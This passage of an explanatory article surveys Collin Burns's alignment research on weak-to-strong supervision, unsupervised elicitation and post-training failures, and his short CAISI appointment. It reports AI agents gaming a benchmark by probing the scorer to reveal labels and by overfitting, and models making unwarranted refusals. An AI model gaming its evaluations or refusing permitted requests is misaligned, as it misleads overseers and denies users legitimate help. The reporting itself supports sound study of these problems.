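where $\hat f$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which would change its answer to "no". With the confidence loss the target is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times1=0.65$, so the answer stays "yes".

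With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. (The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, about half the gap, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor.) The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as intended. But the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and Izmailov said it had negative results on two or three of the 22 datasets. It also didn't help with reward modelling.

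Bootstrapping closes a large gap between models in several small steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. Alignment researchers had long proposed using a chain like this to reach superhuman systems, and this setup let them test the idea. With two intermediate models, the students' accuracy on chess kept improving with size, whereas without them it had levelled off. This makes sense because plain fine-tuning on chess worked well only across small gaps. The other tasks didn't have that pattern, and bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

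For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without telling it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even compared with a ceiling model that had the same extra training. But people or stronger models had written some of the responses, so the text itself may have helped the student.

Another experiment connects this work to Burns's earlier probes. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. This was not a complete method, because the probe still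 needed correct labels.

### How far does the analogy hold?

The paper discusses two ways in which its experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, because they learn from human text. The students had no such practice at imitating small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which the researchers hadn't expected. A superhuman model might instead learn to give the answer a person would give, a problem *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had described. Early experiments in the paper support this concern, since students generalized less well when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate.

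Second, the original training data already contained people's answers to many of these tasks, or to similar ones. GPT-4 was almost certainly trained on simple science questions and their solutions. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many language tasks, so the knowledge wasn't hard to elicit. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to learn from, and what it works out for itself may be harder to elicit. In one test of this, the researchers used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from pictures without labels. Those models still did much better than AlexNet.

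Most of the tasks also required a single short answer, without written reasoning first, so they were far simpler than the long pieces of work that people would struggle to check.

Outside researchers have had mixed results with the proposed improvements. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic setup and tried several variations. Only a version of the confidence loss showed "possible signs" of helping consistently. The original paper also found this method the most promising, but EleutherAI's result is much weaker evidence for it than the paper's reported increase from 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

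An audience member at Burns and Izmailov's talk raised a more basic objection, that the confidence loss gives more weight to the student's own judgement, which seems risky if supervision is meant to make the student behave well. Burns replied that he pictured people as the supervisors, rather than a weak model passing on its good behaviour to a strong one. They would use labels to convey what they wanted, such as an honest answer to whether a statement is true or whether an action follows instructions. This clarifies the purpose of the labels but doesn't remove the risk, because the confidence loss helps only if the student's confident answers are mostly right. None of the main experiments used a student trained to mislead its supervisor.

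### AI agents work on the problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong generalization on their own, much as the superalignment team had hoped an automated researcher would. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of Burns's co-authors on the 2023 paper, worked on the study, but Burns is not an author. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. Both models predicted which chat responses people preferred.

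Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some also cheated, for example by changing a single answer to see whether the score went up, which reveals the correct label. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

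Tests on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is about twice the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method. The full study calls it one of the top methods and gives it a PGR of 0.78, so the researchers may never have tested the method behind the 0.97 at that scale. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge, and they suspect that they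 did it poorly.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, fitted a CCS probe to the student's activations. It decided which of the probe's two groups was correct by choosing the option that agreed with most of the supervisor's labels. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the probe and the supervisor agreed. Burns's two lines of work complement each other here, because CCS can't tell which group is correct, and even a poor supervisor can supply that information.

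In August 2026 Anthropic reported a follow-up in which automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception. Their fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. This is better evidence of transfer across model sizes than the April study offered, although the follow-up no longer dealt with weak-to-strong supervision.

### The end of the team

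The superalignment team lasted less than a year. In November 2023, a few weeks before the paper came out, Sutskever voted with other board members to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes sources who said Sutskever had no part in directing the team after that. He announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) reported that Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Leike later wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

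Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said that OpenAI had never specified how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. One source said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

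Burns left OpenAI between mid-May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and 26 August, when *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among the safety researchers who had left since. It also listed Kirchner and Jeff Wu, two more of the paper's authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on long-term AI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that the company wasn't ready for the systems it was building, but said he couldn't speak for all of them.

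Burns has given no known public reason for leaving OpenAI. There is also no record of what he worked on there after presenting the paper in February 2024. He joined Anthropic that December.

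## What has Burns done since leaving OpenAI?

At Anthropic, Burns was a member of technical staff, a title AI companies give to many of their researchers and engineers. He had left by April 2026. He co-wrote two papers from this period, but he is listed eleventh of fifteen authors on the first and fifth of six on the second, so neither is mainly his work. Little else is known about what he did there.

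### How a model can label its own data

The first paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), returns to Burns's earlier question of how to draw out a model's knowledge when people can't supply the answers. It introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels. Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't use the model's activations to find them.

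The paper illustrates the idea with four claims, each of which needs the label "true" or "false":

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking a program's tests.

To score a set of labels, ICM hides one of them, shows the model the other claims with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

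$$\mathcal P(D)=\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label and $D$ the whole labelled set. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. If claims 2 and 4 are both "true", each label makes the other easier to predict, because both follow from the ordinary meaning of "harmless".

Predictability has an obvious loophole, since labels are also easy to predict if they are all the same. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal I(D)$:

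$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal P(D)-\mathcal I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model predicts each label with 95% confidence when all four are "true", and with 90% confidence when only claims 2 and 4 are. With $\alpha=1$, the first parts are $4\log 0.95\approx-0.21$ and $4\log 0.9\approx-0.42$, so the uniform labels are ahead. But they contradict each other twice, and the formula counts each contradiction in both directions, so their score drops to $-4.21$.

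Calling claims 1 and 3 true instead also avoids contradictions. CCS cannot choose between two opposite answers like these, but ICM can because the model processes the words "true" and "harmless" and assigns the reversed labels a lower probability.

The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so ICM can't try them all. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels. It resolves any contradictions this causes, changing older labels if necessary, and keeps the result if the score has gone up. If the score has gone down by $\Delta$, it still keeps the result with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 1% chance by step 2,560.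 Accepting some lower scores lets the search recover from a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

### How good were the labels?

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks using Meta's Llama models. In GSM8K, the model classifies solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. In TruthfulQA, it classifies claims as true or false on subjects where misconceptions are common, such as whether Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the last task, it identifies which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman.

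| Task | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on supplied labels | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label each) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | Not reported |

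ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels wherever the table includes that comparison. It also did much better than CCS, even though the researchers used CCS's best layer and the better of its two directions. On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels by a modest 2.5 points, and those labels came from a single crowd worker per example.

The blog task is closest to the problem that motivated the work, because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy on the test posts, and their labels for the training examples were right only 53.8% of the time. Without using human judgement, ICM reached almost 80%. The model has no supervisor here, unlike in weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model has to overcome its supervisor's mistakes.

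The researchers at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the correct labels and ran the method again. One co-author also reproduced the findings with separate code on a Claude model. The researchers then tried labels that were just as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these worked considerably worse. They attribute the difference to ICM's labels matching the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes will also be plausible to the model.

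Farquhar and colleagues had objected that many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the answer to this objection, and ICM does depend less on logical checks than CCS. Removing the checks lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

This answers only part of the objection. ICM's prompt names the concept, but the labels depend on how the model interprets that name. If a model interpreted "true" as "what people believe", ICM would presumably label statements by whether people believe them. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence that this didn't happen, since many of the benchmark's wrong answers are popular beliefs. But people had already worked out and written down the right answers, and Llama's training text may even have included the benchmark.

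ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, so people would have to state a preference like that.

### A chatbot trained without human labels

In the paper's most ambitious experiment, the researchers used a variant of ICM to have the pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 model label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Each reward model then scored a new chatbot's answers over 250,000 rounds of training.

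The two chatbots scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat.

This is better evidence of practical use than the benchmarks, and the training data were not in the text Claude was originally trained on. But the judge was another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. The result therefore shows that ICM can reproduce much of what Anthropic's existing process rewards. It does not show that ICM gives good answers where that process fails. People still chose the standard of being helpful, harmless and honest, and Wen and colleagues say people would need to check how a model interprets it.

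A later theory paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), offers a reason why methods like ICM work. A model fitted to a few labelled examples can easily learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Preferring sets of answers to which the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability counteracts this, much as a preference for simple explanations does. The paper argues that no other available starting point gives as strong a worst-case guarantee, because pretrained models have learned from the largest sample of data. This is less reassuring for questions that people can't answer, since most of that data is text people wrote.

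### Chunky post-training

The second paper, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), examines a different way a model's answers can contradict what it has learned. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The paper traces failures like this to post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers build the post-training data from many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. If the examples in a chunk also share an incidental feature, such as a style of wording, the model may learn to respond to that feature.

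The researchers built a tool called SURF to find such failures. It starts from a description of the failure and a large pool of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF then picks features for the next round in proportion to the sum of the scores of the worst cases they appeared in. A feature whose worst cases scored 90 and 80 would be picked five times as often as one with a single case that scored 34.

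SURF found failures in every model tested, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. All 75 of the final prompts for each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models produced unwarranted refusals, compared with only 1% of the 75 for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate of unwarranted contradiction of the user ranged from 9% for Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. SURF had selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet the problem. When the researchers reworded prompts and ran them again, most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the answers, which suggests that the exact wording was not the only cause.

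To look for causes, they used Tülu 3, because Ai2 has published its training data. A second tool, TURF, takes a bad response, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in that data, and counts which prompt features occurred alongside them. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a question used formal language. TURF found formal language in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

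A correlation like this doesn't prove the cause, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers, made such wrong denials less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

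This is good evidence that the chunks caused that failure in Tülu 3. The same explanation is plausible for the commercial models but untested, since their training data are private. The paper also covers only single replies, and its retraining experiments omit the reinforcement learning that usually follows, which can weaken or strengthen these habits.

The findings also matter for benchmarks, the subject of Burns's early work, because a low score may reflect a question's format instead of its difficulty. When the researchers put reasoning questions into a format that had appeared with one-word answers in Tülu 3's training data, the model wrote 70% less and its accuracy fell by 14%. The format barely affected another model, Qwen2.

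### The CAISI appointment

In April 2026 Burns briefly ran, or was in line to run, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but notes that AI companies have no legal duty to follow its advice. The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

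Burns came from Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. According to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which led to a legal battle.

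On 23 April, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but then chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site later corrected the story, which had originally said Burns would leave CAISI.

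The next day the Washington Post published the other account, in which Burns started on the Monday and left on the Thursday. According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, at least some people at the White House hadn't known about his last job when the department picked him.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, who made the decision, and why. The first difference may be partly about wording, since someone can start a job while still completing the paperwork, but the other two are more substantial. Mitchell's sources attributed the decision to the Commerce Department and gave no reason beyond the change of direction, while the Post attributed it to the White House and gave Anthropic as the reason.

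Most later coverage follows the Post. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relays the same account from The Hill. These reports may all come from the Post's sources, so they add little independent support. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (July 2026) repeats that Burns was still onboarding.

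Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the decision in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) described Burns as a "respected AI researcher" and argued that leaving CAISI without stable leadership was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly. He asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the specific justification for removing Burns.

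No official is known to have defended the removal in any detail. A Commerce spokesman came closest, telling Mitchell that Fall would bring the scientific leadership the centre needed. One possible defence is conflict of interest, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models and Burns had only just worked there, though that was equally true when the department picked him.

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*). If so, the department replaced Burns with a stopgap, which fits a hurried removal better than a considered preference for another candidate. The centre still had no permanent leader in November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). By then it had become the Center for Advancing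 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Burns has made no known public statement about the episode, and it is not publicly known where he has worked since. His website lists no employer and doesn't mention CAISI.
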